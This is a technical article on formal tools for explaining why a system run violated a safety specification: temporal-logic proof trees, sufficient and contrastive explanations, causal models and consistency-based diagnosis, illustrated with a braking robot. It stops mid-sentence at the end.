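# Proof-Theoretic and Causal Tools for Explaining Why a System Violated a Safety Specification

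## Specifications, violations and the questions an explanation answers

A safety specification is a formal statement of which runs of a system are acceptable. Engineers write specifications for circuits, car software and robots in a logic exact enough that a program can decide whether a given run obeys them. Two families of tools help explain why a run violated its specification. Proof-theoretic tools derive the violation from the recorded facts and keep only the facts, lines of code or parts that the derivation needs. Causal tools examine what would have happened if some part had behaved differently. Both kinds of result are called explanations, but they often answer different questions.

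### Rules about time

Most of the systems at issue are reactive, meaning that they take inputs from their surroundings and respond with outputs at every step, indefinitely. A trace is the record of one run, with the values of the observed variables at each step. Frenkel and Rutman Moshe (2026), in *Sufficient Reasons and Explanations for Reactive Systems*, call linear temporal logic the prominent logic for reasoning about such systems. The logic starts from propositions that are true or false at a given step ("a person is present"), joins them with *and*, *or*, *not* and *if*, and adds operators that refer to other steps, three of which are enough here. "Next A" holds at a step if A holds one step later. "Eventually A" holds if A holds now or at some later step. "Always A" holds if A holds now and at every later step. A trace satisfies a rule if the rule holds at the trace's first step.

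*Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot with two duties. Whenever there is a request, it must eventually make a delivery, and whenever its battery is low, it must charge at the next step. The paper's logic works on finite logs, where "next A" can be read in two ways. Under the strict reading, "next A" is false at the last recorded step because no next step exists, so a low battery at that step violates the charging rule whatever else the log contains. Under the weak reading ("if there is a next step, A holds there"), a low battery at the last step does not violate the rule. Anyone who explains a violation near the end of a log has to know which reading the rule uses, because the violation may be due only to where the recording stopped.

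### A robot that fails to brake

A small system is enough to show how the tools differ. A mobile robot has a camera, a lidar (which measures distance with laser light), a planner and a brake. All variables are 0 or 1.

| Variable | Meaning | How it should get its value | Recorded value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | a person is in the way | from the surroundings | 1 |
| c | the camera reports a person | c = x | 0 |
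| l | the lidar reports a person | l = x | 0 |
| p | the planner orders braking | p = c or l | 0 |
| b | the brake engages, one step later | b = p | 0 |

The specification is "always, if x then next b", with the weak reading of "next", where x means a person is present and b means the brake is on. In the recorded run, a person is present, both sensors miss the person, the planner gives no order, and the brake is off one step later, so the trace violates the specification.

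The robot has two variants. In the first, the planner requires both sensors to agree before it brakes, so p = c and l. The second keeps the original planner but adds an override between it and the brake, with o = p and b = p and not o, so the override cancels every braking command. The variants are useful because all three robots, given the same sensor readings, log the same values of x, c, l, p and b, so any tool that uses only those values must treat the three designs alike.

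### What a model checker returns

Engineers often find a violation before anything has gone wrong in the field. One way to do this is with a model checker, a program that takes a mathematical model of a system and a specification and decides whether every trace of the model satisfies the specification. If some trace does not, the program returns one such trace as a counterexample. If every trace does, it can return a certificate, which is a proof that another program can check.

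*Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* (Froleyks, Yu et al., 2025) defines counterexamples and certificates exactly for circuits. A counterexample is a finite sequence of states that begins in a permitted starting state, follows the circuit's transition rules at each step, and ends in a state that breaks the required property. One checks it by simulating the circuit. The certificate is based on an inductive invariant, a condition that holds in every starting state, carries over from any state to its successor, and implies the required property. If the robot's sensors never fail, and we add a bit m that stores whether a person was present one step earlier, then "b equals m" is such an invariant. Both bits start at 0 and take the current value of x at each step, so they stay equal. Whenever m is 1, b is therefore also 1, as the rule requires.

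The competition's organisers made both kinds of evidence mandatory in 2024, and nine model checkers took part, up from three in the previous edition. Validating all 248 results from the winner added 34% to its running time, and replaying counterexamples took only 2% of that added time. The competition's site, HWMCC, lists both requirements again for gate-level circuits in the next edition. The field is therefore doing well on the narrow problem of making verdicts trustworthy.

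In epistemological terms, according to the survey *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (Baier, Funke and colleagues, 2021), a model checker provides knowledge that a system satisfies or violates its specification but little understanding of why. The robot's counterexample is two steps long and can be read at a glance. Counterexamples from real designs can be very long and complex, as *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (Chockler, 2016) points out. Nothing in such a trace marks which of its thousands of values mattered. Positive results need explaining too. A specification passes "vacuously" when some part of it has no influence on the result, as the robot's rule would in a building where nobody ever walks. Chockler cites experience at IBM that about 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design,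 and that each such case pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the assumed environment.

Engineers at the car supplier Bosch reported much the same difficulty. Kaleeswaran, Nordmann and colleagues (2023) surveyed 41 of them for *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results and their Explanation*. Of these, 21 said it was hard to identify inconsistent formal specifications, and several said that reading verification results was a main obstacle. In a second study, 13 engineers familiar with formal methods compared raw model-checker output with an annotated version that named the faulty components and highlighted the erroneous states. Most found the annotated version quicker and easier to understand. The experiment had no control group, relied largely on participants' impressions, and tested the researchers' own tool, so it is stronger evidence that engineers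 want such explanations than that the explanations help them.

### Equations and interventions

A structural causal model adds what the log lacks, a description of how the values came about. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, divides the model's variables into exogenous ones, whose values come from outside the model, and endogenous ones, each with an equation that determines its value from the values of other variables. A context assigns a value to every exogenous variable. If no variable depends on itself through a loop, each context has exactly one solution, which can be found by working through the equations in order of dependence.

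For the robot, the bits x, h and k are exogenous, where h records whether the camera is working and k records whether the lidar is working. The equations are c = x and h, l = x and k, p = c or l, b = p. They contain no loop because b refers to the following step. The context x = 1, h = 0, k = 0 reproduces the recorded run.

An intervention replaces a variable's equation with a constant and recomputes everything that depends on that variable. Forcing c to 1 makes p and b equal 1, so the robot brakes. The lidar still reads 0 because its equation does not include the camera. Forcing p to 1 instead makes b equal 1 but leaves both sensors at 0. The effects run only downstream, which distinguishes structural equations from ordinary algebraic ones. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, note that some questions call for the opposite, "backtracking" reasoning (if the planner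 had ordered braking, a sensor must have seen something), which interventions rule out by construction.

In the recorded run, the camera's miss and the lidar's miss are each a but-for cause of the violation, because correcting either one would have prevented it. In the variant where the planner needs both sensors, forcing c to 1 leaves p at 0, so neither miss alone passes the but-for test, though correcting both would have made the robot brake. In the variant with the override, even correcting both would not have made it brake, because any braking command triggers its own cancellation. The but-for test thus gives three different verdicts on the same log. The Halpern–Pearl definitions address cases where the test seems to fail by holding some variables fixed while testing a suspected cause. Any such verdict depends on the model's equations, and an analyst who leaves out the override will blame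 the sensors even though correcting them would not have prevented the violation.

All of this concerns actual causation, which is about what caused a particular event. Halpern's example is the claim that a car's faulty brakes, and not the rain or the driver's drunkenness, caused the accident. General causation concerns kinds of events, as in "smoking causes lung cancer". *From verification to causality-based explications* (Baier, 2022), a set of lecture slides on the same research programme, defines a necessary cause as one that must precede every occurrence of the effect, and a sufficient cause as one that the effect always follows. For the original robot, with a brake that obeys, a camera miss is necessary for a failure to stop for a person but not sufficient, since a working lidar would still trigger the brake. The general claim "camera misses make the robot run people over" is therefore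 false, even though the robot in the recorded run would have stopped had the camera seen the person.

An incident investigation starts from an observed failure and needs to find its actual causes, whereas a design review reasons forward from a model and can use general causes. Investigators therefore rely on the less settled theory. According to *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), every existing framework defines general causation precisely, but no universal mathematical definition of actual causation has been found, and some researchers have stopped looking for one and accept several definitions side by side.

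### Four questions about one violation

"Why did the robot break the rule?" can mean at least four things, and the recorded run answers each differently.

Asking why a system violated its specification can mean asking why this trace breaks the rule. Here, it does so because a person was present and the brake was off one step later. Those two facts guarantee the violation whatever the rest of the log contains, so the explanation doesn't need to mention the sensors. Proof trees and sufficient reasons (minimal sets of observed facts that guarantee the violation) answer this question using only the trace and the specification. Finding the answer is not trivial when the rule is a page long. Chockler describes a verification engineer who neither wrote the circuit nor has to repair it, but who must find out which condition of a complicated formula failed, and when, before anyone can start debugging.

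Someone else may want to know why the system produced the trace. The equations show that the sensors missed the person, so the planner gave no order, and the brake therefore stayed off. Structural causal models and definitions of actual cause can be used to answer this question. Under these definitions, p = 0 is one of the causes, because forcing the planner's output to 1 would have stopped the robot.

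Yet the planner correctly computed "c or l" from the two zeros it received. A separate question is which component failed to do what it should, where a component is any part that one can blame or replace, such as a module, a line of code, an agent or a unit inside a neural network. Contracts and model-based diagnosis answer this question by comparing each part's behaviour with a statement of what that part should do. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Graebener, Incer and Murray, 2025) uses contracts that pair assumptions about a component's inputs with guarantees about its outputs. A component fails its contract only if the assumptions held and the guarantees did not; if the assumptions were false, the contract is idle and the component is not at fault. Both of the robot's sensors fail their contracts, while the planner and brake keep theirs. The planner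 would still not be at fault under the stronger contract "assuming at least one sensor is right, p equals x", which is idle in this run because both sensors are wrong.

Verdicts of this kind are only as good as the contracts. A planner that requires both sensors meets the written duty "p = c and l", even if that duty was a design mistake. In the recorded run, the override satisfies even a contract requiring b = p. It would violate that contract as soon as the planner ordered braking, but the planner never did. Graebener and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a fault that plays no part in the observed system-level violation.

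Finally, an engineer may ask what change would have prevented the violation. Contrastive explanations answer this from the log. Each is a minimal set of observed facts whose change can remove the violation. Interventions answer the same question from the model. Using only the log, there are two minimal changes, setting b to 1 or setting x to 0. Setting x to 0 means removing the person, which satisfies the rule without repairing anything. Fionda and colleagues consider every possible trace of the same length, including traces the system could never generate, whereas Frenkel and Rutman Moshe base the alternatives on a model of the system and its inputs. The robot's equations show that one working sensor is enough in the original design, although two sensors were at fault. The stricter planner needs both sensors to work. The variant with the override needs the override disabled and a sensor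 working.

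## Why a recorded run breaks its specification: proof trees and sufficient reasons

A monitor is a program that reads the trace of a running system and reports, usually as a single bit per step, whether the specification holds. Fast monitors use complicated algorithms, so the reader has to trust the algorithm and its code. The reader also has to work out which part of a long rule failed. A monitor can ease both problems by outputting a derivation of its verdict from the recorded facts, for another program to check and a person to read.

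### Deriving a violation

*Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* (Lima, Herasimau and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor of this kind. Its derivations contain two kinds of statement, "A holds at step i" and "A fails at step i". Each rule derives such a statement about a formula from statements about its parts, down to individual recorded values. The table gives the main rules for failure, without time limits. It includes "A until B", an operator that the robot's rule does not use. "A until B" holds at step i if B holds at step i or later, and A holds at every step from i until B holds.

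| Formula | What a proof of failure at step i needs |
|---|---|
| a recorded variable a | the record shows a = 0 at step i |
| if A then B | a proof that A holds at step i and a proof that B fails there |
| next A | a proof that A fails at step i + 1 |
| always A | some step j, at or after i, and a proof that A fails at j |
| eventually A | proofs that A fails at every step from i onwards |
| A until B | either proofs that B fails at every step from i onwards, or some step j, at or after i, with a proof that A fails at j and proofs that B fails at every step from i to j |

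"A until B" can fail because B never holds or because A fails before B holds. If A fails first, at step j, the proof can ignore everything after j, since A would not have held continuously up to any later B. On a finite log, the strict reading of "next" also needs a rule that "next A" fails at the last step, whatever A is.

The proof tree for the braking robot's violation is:

```
"always (if x then next b)" fails at step 0
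└─ "if x then next b" fails at step 0
   ├─ x holds at step 0            (record: x = 1)
   └─ "next b" fails at step 0
      └─ b fails at step 1         (record: b = 0)
```

The tree has five rule applications and uses two recorded values.

Lima and colleagues prove that these rules are sound and complete, meaning that a proof that a formula fails at a step exists exactly when the formula does fail there. They kept the rules close to the meaning of the operators, so the rule in the table goes directly to a violation at step 500. Some other proof systems unfold "always A" into "A now, and always A from the next step", and need hundreds of unfoldings to reach the same violation.

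A verdict can have several proofs. The paper's example is the rule "a since (b and c)", which requires that b and c held together at some earlier step and that a held at every step after it. ("Since" is the mirror image of "until".) That earlier step must also lie between one and two time units ago, a window that contains four steps in the example. One proof shows that c did not hold at any of the four, which takes nine rule applications. Another needs only six, because it shows that a did not hold at the third step, which rules out the first two, and then that b did not hold at the third or fourth. The monitor always returns a proof with the fewest rule applications, on the reasonable assumption that small proofs tend to be easier to understand.

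### From repeating traces to streams with data

The approach began with counterexamples from model checkers. On unending runs, the rule "eventually b" fails only if b never happens, and no finite beginning can show that. Model checkers therefore report a lasso, a finite beginning followed by a loop that repeats forever. Basin, Bhatt and Traytel, in *Optimal Proofs for LTL on Lasso Words* (2018), gave proof rules for linear temporal logic on lassos and an algorithm that finds the best proof according to an order of preference chosen by the user. Lima and colleagues recount that Simon Yuan later found a flaw, in a bachelor's thesis, in the claim that this algorithm is correct. Yuan repaired the claim by restricting the orders of preference. In another thesis, Andrei Herasimau relaxed the restriction while verifying the result in a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

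If experts can get the algorithm's correctness argument wrong, its output should be checked independently. In Lima and colleagues' tool, Explanator2, about 4,000 lines of ordinary code search for a small proof, and a separate checker tests whether each rule application in it is legitimate. The checker comes from 19,000 lines of definitions and proofs in the proof assistant Isabelle, which establish that it accepts only valid proofs. An error in the search code may therefore produce a proof that the checker rejects, but it can't make the checker accept a wrong verdict. The team also used a slower verified program, which computes the size of the smallest proof, to test whether the search code finds minimal proofs.

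Explanator2 also moved from lassos to live streams and from linear to metric temporal logic, which attaches time limits to the operators ("eventually, within three seconds"). One of its test cases requires an event p to occur at least every three time units between an event q and a later event r. The stream has q at time 56, nothing from 57 to 60, and r at 61. The proof of the violation at time 61 has two branches. One shows that the rule applies, because r has just occurred and q occurred at 56. The other shows that neither p nor q occurred from 58 to 61, so the required p is missing. A user can open these branches one at a time in a table of time steps and subformulas.

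Real logs also carry data such as user names and countries. *WHYMON*, by Lima, Huerta y Munive and Traytel, presents a successor tool for metric first-order temporal logic, whose formulas can contain variables ("some user u logged in from country c"). WhyMon has to explain a verdict for every assignment of values to the variables, and there may be infinitely many. Finitely many proof trees are enough because most values never occur in the log and behave alike. The tool sorts the assignments into groups with a decision tree and stores one proof tree per group. *Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, by the same researchers, sets out the underlying theory and again pairs the monitor with a formally verified checker.

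Their case study concerns stolen passwords. In a synthetic dataset modelled on the logins of a Norwegian telecommunications company, 97% of the attacks come from an address the account does not usually use. The researchers wrote a formula for an account that changes country between logins and ran WhyMon on 150 steps of data around a known takeover. There, an account logs in from Norway and, about four minutes later, from Romania. The study shows that a realistic policy can be written and its verdict explained, but it does not measure how well the policy detects attacks, because the researchers chose the segment knowing it contained a takeover.

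These tools all explain a verdict on a single trace, but some specifications concern several traces. *Rich Counter-Examples for Temporal-Epistemic Logic Model Checking* (Busard and Pecheur, 2012) uses a guessing game in which Bob may ask three questions about a hidden number between 10 and 100 and must learn whether it is prime. In the counterexample, the number is 19, and Bob learns that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide it. That run alone does not show that Bob still doesn't know whether the number is prime. The explanation must add other situations that look the same to him, some with a prime number and some with a composite one such as 49. The paper's counterexamples therefore branch, and each state is labelled with the part of the formula it explains. In the worst case, their size grows exponentially with the length of the formula.

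### What a checked proof guarantees

A proof tree is correct only relative to the log. In *SoK*, a survey of how intrusion detectors handle time and evidence, Heinzl and Nissl (2026) distinguish several guarantees that people tend to conflate. A specification may define unambiguously what counts as a violation, an algorithm may be proved to compute that definition, and a certificate (their example is WhyMon's proof trees) may let someone check a single output. None of these shows that the log describes what happened.

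Heinzl and Nissl also point out that a certificate holds only for the version of the data it was checked against. A late record that adds a true fact leaves some derivations intact, but it can invalidate any that rely on something being absent. The robot's tree relies on such an absence. If the robot logs only brake activations, then b = 0 at step 1 means that no activation record has arrived, so one delayed record would invalidate the proof.

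A monitor can make errors before it applies any logic, as an example from air traffic control shows. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (Luvini, Longo and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that turns radio exchanges and surveillance data into a trace, checks it against temporal rules derived from international procedures, and reports each violation with the breached obligation and the supporting observations. The monitor's logic returned the expected verdict in all 1,495 synthetic situations. On real traffic, the complete pipeline reached an F1 score of 0.85 against violations marked by human annotators (F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of violations found, and its maximum is 1). The real-traffic test also requires turning speech into facts, which is hard and may explain part of the gap, though the two tests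 use different data. If the monitor assigns an instruction to the wrong aircraft, it can blame the wrong pilot even when every later step of the derivation is valid.

### Locking and unlocking recorded facts

A proof tree follows the wording of the rule and gives one way of reaching the verdict. Fionda and colleagues instead define explanations directly on the recorded facts, where a fact is the value of one variable at one step. Locking a set of facts means considering every trace of the same length that matches the record on those facts, with all other values free to vary.

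A sufficient reason for a violation is a set of recorded facts such that every trace agreeing with them violates the specification, and no fact can be dropped without losing that guarantee. A contrastive explanation is a set of recorded facts such that some trace agrees with all the other recorded facts and satisfies the specification, and again no fact can be dropped. Fionda and colleagues prove that their two definitions match those of "abductive" and "contrastive" explanations in the literature on explaining classifiers, if one treats the specification as a classifier that sorts traces into compliant and violating.

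Their example of a delivery robot, which must answer requests and recharge, illustrates the definitions. The recorded trace has two steps, and "next" has its strict reading.

| | Step 0 | Step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| req (a request arrives) | 1 | 1 |
| deliver | 0 | 0 |
| low (the battery is low) | 0 | 1 |
| charge | 0 | 0 |

Write low1 for "the battery is low at step 1", "not deliver0" for "no delivery at step 0", and so on. For traces of two steps, the specification comes down to four conditions:

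- low1 is false, because no later step exists at which the robot could charge
- if low0, then charge1
- if req1, then deliver1
- if req0, then deliver0 or deliver1

The record satisfies the condition on low0, since the battery was not low at step 0, and breaks the rest. Each broken condition yields a sufficient reason: {low1}, {req1, not deliver1} and {req0, not deliver0, not deliver1}. The last is minimal because a trace can comply if any one of its facts is allowed to change. If req0 can change, a trace with no requests and no low battery complies. If "not deliver0" can change, the robot can deliver at step 0, and if "not deliver1" can change, it can deliver at step 1. The set {req1, not deliver1} is also minimal, because cancelling the request or delivering at step 1 satisfies the corresponding condition.

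A proof tree would give only one of these reasons. With the rules above, proving the violation through low1 takes five rule applications (for "and", "always", "if", the recorded value of low, and the missing next step). Proving it through the undelivered request at step 1 takes six, and through the one at step 0 takes seven. A monitor that returns the smallest proof would therefore report only the battery problem, and fixing that alone would not make the trace compliant.

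The facts at the leaves of a proof tree always guarantee the verdict, since any trace that agrees with them supports the same tree, but they need not be a minimal set. Suppose the rule is "either the brake is on and a person is present, or the brake is on and no person is present", and the record shows the brake off and no person present. The rule is equivalent to "the brake is on". Sufficient reasons depend on what a rule means and not on how it is phrased, so the only one here is that the brake is off. A proof, however, has to refute both halves of the rule as written, and it can refute the first half by citing either the brake being off or the absence of a person. Both proofs have five rule applications, so a tool that selects proofs by counting rule applications may return the one that includes the irrelevant absence of a person.

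### Reasons and repairs determine each other

The contrastive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the sufficient reasons, meaning the minimal sets that contain at least one fact from every reason. In the delivery trace, every hitting set must contain low1, which is a sufficient reason on its own. Adding "not deliver1" hits both remaining reasons. A set without "not deliver1" must contain req1 to hit {req1, not deliver1}, and either req0 or "not deliver0" to hit the last reason. The three contrastive explanations are therefore {low1, not deliver1}, {low1, req1, req0} and {low1, req1, not deliver0}, and each leads to a compliant trace.

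| Contrastive explanation | Trace after the change | Why it complies |
|---|---|---|
| {low1, not deliver1} | request; then request and delivery | the delivery at step 1 answers both requests, and the battery is never low |
| {low1, req1, not deliver0} | request and delivery; then nothing | the only request is answered at once |
| {low1, req1, req0} | nothing; then nothing | no request and no low battery, so no duty arises |

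None of the sets can be smaller. If low1 stays as recorded, the battery duty fails at the last step. If any other fact in a set stays as recorded, at least one request still has no delivery.

In general, the sets that can repair the trace are exactly the hitting sets of the sufficient reasons, so the minimal repairs are the minimal hitting sets. If a set E misses some sufficient reason, all the facts of that reason stay locked when E is unlocked, and they guarantee the violation, so E cannot repair the trace. If E hits every sufficient reason, the facts outside E contain no complete sufficient reason, so they do not guarantee the violation. Some trace that agrees with all of them therefore complies, which means E can repair the trace. The relation also holds in reverse. The minimal hitting sets of the three contrastive explanations in the table are {low1}, {req1, not deliver1} and {req0,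 not deliver0, not deliver1}, which are the original reasons.

Under the weak reading of "next", {low1} is no longer a reason, and low1 no longer appears in any contrastive explanation. Adding one delivery at step 1 would then repair the whole trace.

Fionda and colleagues also connect these sets to a causal definition from *Causal Detection in Linear Temporal Counterexamples* (Meng and Alrajeh, 2025), which specialises Halpern's account of causality to counterexamples on finite traces. As Fionda and colleagues restate it, a minimal cause of a violation is a set of recorded facts such that reversing all of them makes the trace comply, while reversing only some of them does not. A contrastive explanation only permits its facts to change, but if it is minimal, all of them must be reversed, because any smaller group that restored compliance would itself be a contrastive explanation. Provided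 that the trace keeps its length, the two definitions therefore pick out the same sets, so a tool for finding one kind also finds the other.

### Computing them

Standard solvers can find both kinds of explanation. The solver receives the specification as a constraint that must hold, plus one optional constraint for each recorded fact, such as "low1 is true". Since the trace violates the specification, these constraints cannot all hold. An unsatisfiable core is a subset of the optional constraints that contradicts the specification, and a minimal core is a sufficient reason. A correction set is a set of optional constraints whose removal makes the rest consistent, and a minimal correction set is a contrastive explanation. When the optional constraints instead describe how components should work, a core is a conflict and a minimal correction set is a diagnosis.

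The simplest way to find one sufficient reason is to lock all the facts, then try unlocking them one at a time, leaving a fact unlocked if the violation is still guaranteed. The result depends on the order. In the delivery trace, if low1 is unlocked first, the requests still guarantee the violation, and then unlocking req0 and "not deliver0" leaves {req1, not deliver1}. Unlocking the requests and deliveries first leaves {low1}.

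Every test in this procedure checks whether any trace of the given length agrees with the locked facts and satisfies the specification. Fionda and colleagues show that deciding whether unlocking a given set of facts can repair a trace is NP-complete. A proposed trace is easy to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The complementary problem, deciding whether a given set guarantees the violation, is coNP-complete. The procedure needs only one test per fact. Listing every explanation is much harder, because there may be exponentially many.

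Their implementation uses answer set programming, in which a solver searches for solutions to a problem described by logical rules. They tested it on six real event logs, one of which tracks hospital patients with sepsis. A learning tool extracted the specifications from the logs, so they describe regularities in the data, not safety rules that someone wrote. Each of the 3,422 distinct traces gave one problem, which was to explain why the trace violated or complied with its specification. With ten seconds of computing time per problem, the program listed every explanation for about 30% of the problems. This rate varied widely between logs, with 79 of 80 traces completed in one and 312 of 1,478 in another. The program took 0.09 seconds on average to find the first sufficient reason and about one second to find the first contrastive explanation, though in 155 cases it found no contrastive explanation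 before time ran out.

Among the completed problems, the median sufficient reason had 4 to 6 facts, depending on the log, and the median contrastive explanation had 12 to 20. A single sufficient reason is therefore short enough to read. But the median number of sufficient reasons per trace ranged from 12 to 177, and the definitions don't rank them, so the first one the solver finds for an engineer may be unimportant.

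Fionda and colleagues also compared their program with caupybara, Meng and Alrajeh's tool, which tries candidate causes in order of increasing size. The test specification consisted of N rules of the same form as the robot's ("always, if a then next b", with the weak reading), and the trace broke each rule once. The trace has N sufficient reasons, with two facts each, and 2^N contrastive explanations, because each broken rule can be repaired by either removing a or adding b. Caupybara exceeded the ten-second limit beyond N = 4, even when it had to find only one cause, while their program listed all the explanations up to N = 12. A log in which the robot failed to brake twelve times would likewise have 4,096 contrastive explanations but only twelve sufficient reasons, one for each failure, so the reasons are more useful for long logs with repeated violations.

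### Facts that vary freely

All these definitions let each recorded fact change independently of the others. In the delivery trace, one "repair" cancels both customers' requests, and every repair removes the low battery at step 1 without accounting for what drained it. A person can ignore such repairs, but the definitions do not distinguish what the robot controls from what its surroundings impose.

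One of the two contrastive explanations for the braking robot changes only the brake. In the resulting trace, both sensors miss the person and the planner gives no order, but the brake engages anyway. None of the three designs can produce this trace. No explanation includes the camera's miss, although correcting it would have stopped the robot in the original design. Applied to this log, Meng and Alrajeh's definition also excludes the miss from every cause, because nothing in the calculation connects the camera to the brake.

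Such explanations justify the verdict but do not explain why the robot behaved as it did. If the alternatives were limited to traces that the design can produce, as in Frenkel and Rutman Moshe's method, the variant with the override would be easy to identify. Its brake can never engage, so the person's presence alone would be a sufficient reason for the violation.

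## Finding the faulty part from a contradiction: diagnosis, unsatisfiable cores and interpolants

The braking robot's log does not connect the camera to the brake. An engineer can make the connection by writing down how each component behaves when it works, then looking for a contradiction between those statements and what happened. Reiter built a general theory of fault-finding on this idea in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (1987). Given a description of a system and an observation that conflicts with how the system should behave, the goal is to find the components whose malfunction would explain the conflict.

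### Assuming that every part works

Reiter's approach, known as consistency-based diagnosis, describes each component with a statement that applies only while the component works. The robot needs four:

- if the camera works, c = x
- if the lidar works, l = x
- if the planner works, p = c or l
- if the brake works, b = p

These statements don't specify how a broken component behaves, so a broken camera may output anything, including the correct result. Such descriptions are called weak fault models.

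A conflict is a set of components that cannot all be working, given the observation. A diagnosis is a set of components such that the contradiction disappears if those components are faulty and all the others work. Engineers usually want minimal diagnoses, which contain no unnecessary components.

Suppose the engineer knows only that a person was present and the brake stayed off (x = 1, b = 0). If the camera works, c = 1. If the planner also works, p = 1, and if the brake works, b = 1, which contradicts the observation. This derivation doesn't assume that the lidar works, so {camera, planner, brake} is a conflict. The same derivation through the lidar gives {lidar, planner, brake}. Both conflicts are minimal. For example, a working planner and brake are consistent with the observation if both sensors may have reported 0.

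The survey *How should I compute my candidates?* (2022) restates Reiter's result that the minimal diagnoses are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal conflicts. The same relation links repairs to sufficient reasons. The robot has three minimal diagnoses: {planner}, {brake} and {camera, lidar}.

A program can find diagnoses without listing every conflict in advance. It asks a theorem prover for one conflict, say {camera, planner, brake}, and tries declaring each member faulty in turn. Declaring either the planner or the brake faulty removes every contradiction, so each is a diagnosis on its own. Declaring the camera faulty leaves a contradiction involving the lidar, and the prover returns a second conflict, {lidar, planner, brake}. Adding the lidar completes the diagnosis {camera, lidar}, while adding the planner or the brake only enlarges a diagnosis already found. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson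 showed that Reiter's published algorithm for this kind of search could miss diagnoses under certain conditions, and gave a corrected version with a proof.

Further measurements change the list. If the log also contains c = 0, the camera did not behave as described, so {camera} is a conflict by itself. The diagnoses become {camera, lidar}, {camera, planner} and {camera, brake}, because a second fault must have stopped the lidar's signal from reaching the brake. If the log contains l = 0 and p = 0 as well, the lidar also did not behave as described, but the planner and brake did. The only minimal diagnosis is then {camera, lidar}.

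Both sensors are therefore faulty, yet correcting either one alone would have prevented the violation. A diagnosis must explain every recorded value, and a broken camera alone cannot explain the lidar's 0. An intervention on the camera recomputes the planner's order and the brake's response instead of keeping their recorded values. A mechanic needs the diagnosis to decide which parts to replace, but it does not show which single correction would have stopped the robot.

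### Diagnoses as causes of a contradiction

Bertossi (2026), in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, precisely links diagnosis and causation. The paper treats "this component works" as a reversible assumption. A component is a counterfactual cause if declaring it alone faulty removes the contradiction. It is an actual cause if the contradiction remains when some other components are declared faulty, but disappears when this component is declared faulty too. The other components form a contingency set, which Halpern and Pearl use to handle backups.

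The paper's main proposition is that a component is a counterfactual cause exactly when it is a diagnosis on its own, and that it is an actual cause with a minimal contingency set exactly when it belongs to a minimal diagnosis. The contingency set is then the rest of that diagnosis.

Bertossi gives no proof, but one follows from a property of weak fault models: declaring more components faulty can never bring a contradiction back. If one member is removed from a minimal diagnosis, the remainder is not a diagnosis, so the contradiction returns. Putting the member back removes the contradiction again, so the member is an actual cause with the remainder as its contingency set. Conversely, a cause and its minimal contingency set together remove the contradiction, so they form a diagnosis. This diagnosis is minimal because any smaller diagnosis inside it would have to contain the cause, since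 the contingency set alone is not enough. The other members of that smaller diagnosis would then form a smaller contingency set, which contradicts the minimality of the original one.

The paper also gives each cause a degree of responsibility, 1/(1 + n), where n is the size of its smallest contingency set. If the engineer sees only x = 1 and b = 0, the planner and brake each score 1 and each sensor scores 1/2. With the full log, each sensor still scores 1/2, and the planner and brake drop to 0.

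The proposition's causes are causes of the contradiction between the model and the log, and "changing" the camera means declaring it broken, not making it report the person. The proposition therefore does not show whether correcting a faulty sensor would have prevented the violation. The camera's miss is a but-for cause of the violation under the robot's equations, but the camera is not a counterfactual cause under Bertossi's definition, given the full log. The proposition also covers only propositional logic and weak fault models. It is still useful for computation because algorithms for finding diagnoses can also find causes. Bertossi reports that earlier work used them this way to explain answers to database queries.

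### Which statement to change

In ordinary debugging, the computer usually executes every statement as written, so no component departs from its description. The contradiction arises between the program and what the programmer wanted. Jose and Majumdar (2010), in *Cause Clue Clauses*, therefore search for minimal sets of statements whose replacement could make a failing run succeed. Their tool, BugAssist, works as follows:

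1. It translates the run into constraints on the program's variables, creating a new copy of a variable each time its value changes.
2. It marks the test's input and the required result as hard constraints, which must hold. Otherwise the solver could "fix" the failure by changing the test or the requirement.
3. It gives each statement a switch. While the switch is on, the statement's constraint applies, and while it is off, the statement may produce any value. Keeping a switch on is a soft constraint, which the solver may give up. A statement inside a loop has one switch, however often it runs.
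4. A maximum-satisfiability solver satisfies all the hard constraints and as many soft ones as possible. The statements whose switches are off are the suspects.
5. BugAssist forbids that set of suspects and calls the solver again, until no further set exists.

In the paper's example, a function reads from an array whose valid positions are 0, 1 and 2. Given the input 1, it adds 2 and tries to read position 3. The hard constraints are that the input is 1 and that the position is below 3. The solver first switches off the statement that adds 2; adding −1, 0 or 1 instead would have kept the position valid. It then identifies the condition that sent the run to that statement. BugAssist can also test simple repairs, such as raising or lowering a constant by one. Here, changing the 2 to 3 still fails, but changing it to 1 works.

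Jose and Majumdar tested BugAssist mainly on TCAS, a 173-line aircraft collision-avoidance program, using versions into which other researchers had inserted realistic bugs. The original program supplied the correct outputs. BugAssist's list of suspect lines included the bug in 1,367 of 1,440 failing runs, or 95%, and on average a programmer had to check about 14 lines, or 8% of the code. In one version, someone had typed 300 instead of 100. BugAssist listed the faulty line for all 69 failing tests, but it also listed seven other lines. One was the statement that returns the final answer, which is a suspect because changing it can always produce the required output. Being listed is therefore only weak evidence that a line is faulty, and the 95% measures only how often the list includes the bug. Most real projects also lack a correct copy of the program to supply the expected output.

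The method was harder to scale to four other programs of 374 to 726 lines, where the researchers first had to shorten the runs with other techniques. Even after shortening, one run of a scheduling program produced almost 14 million logical clauses, and finding the bug took about 11 hours. In another program, the tool failed to identify the exact faulty line because the shortening had replaced the relevant variable with a constant.

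The same procedure identifies the robot's effective corrections. The hard constraints are now x = 1 and b = 1, meaning that a person is present and the robot brakes. The soft constraints describe what each part did: both sensors reported 0, and the planner and brake followed their equations. Dropping a part's constraint lets the solver choose the part's output, which amounts to an intervention with the most helpful value. Applied to all three designs, the two methods give quite different answers:

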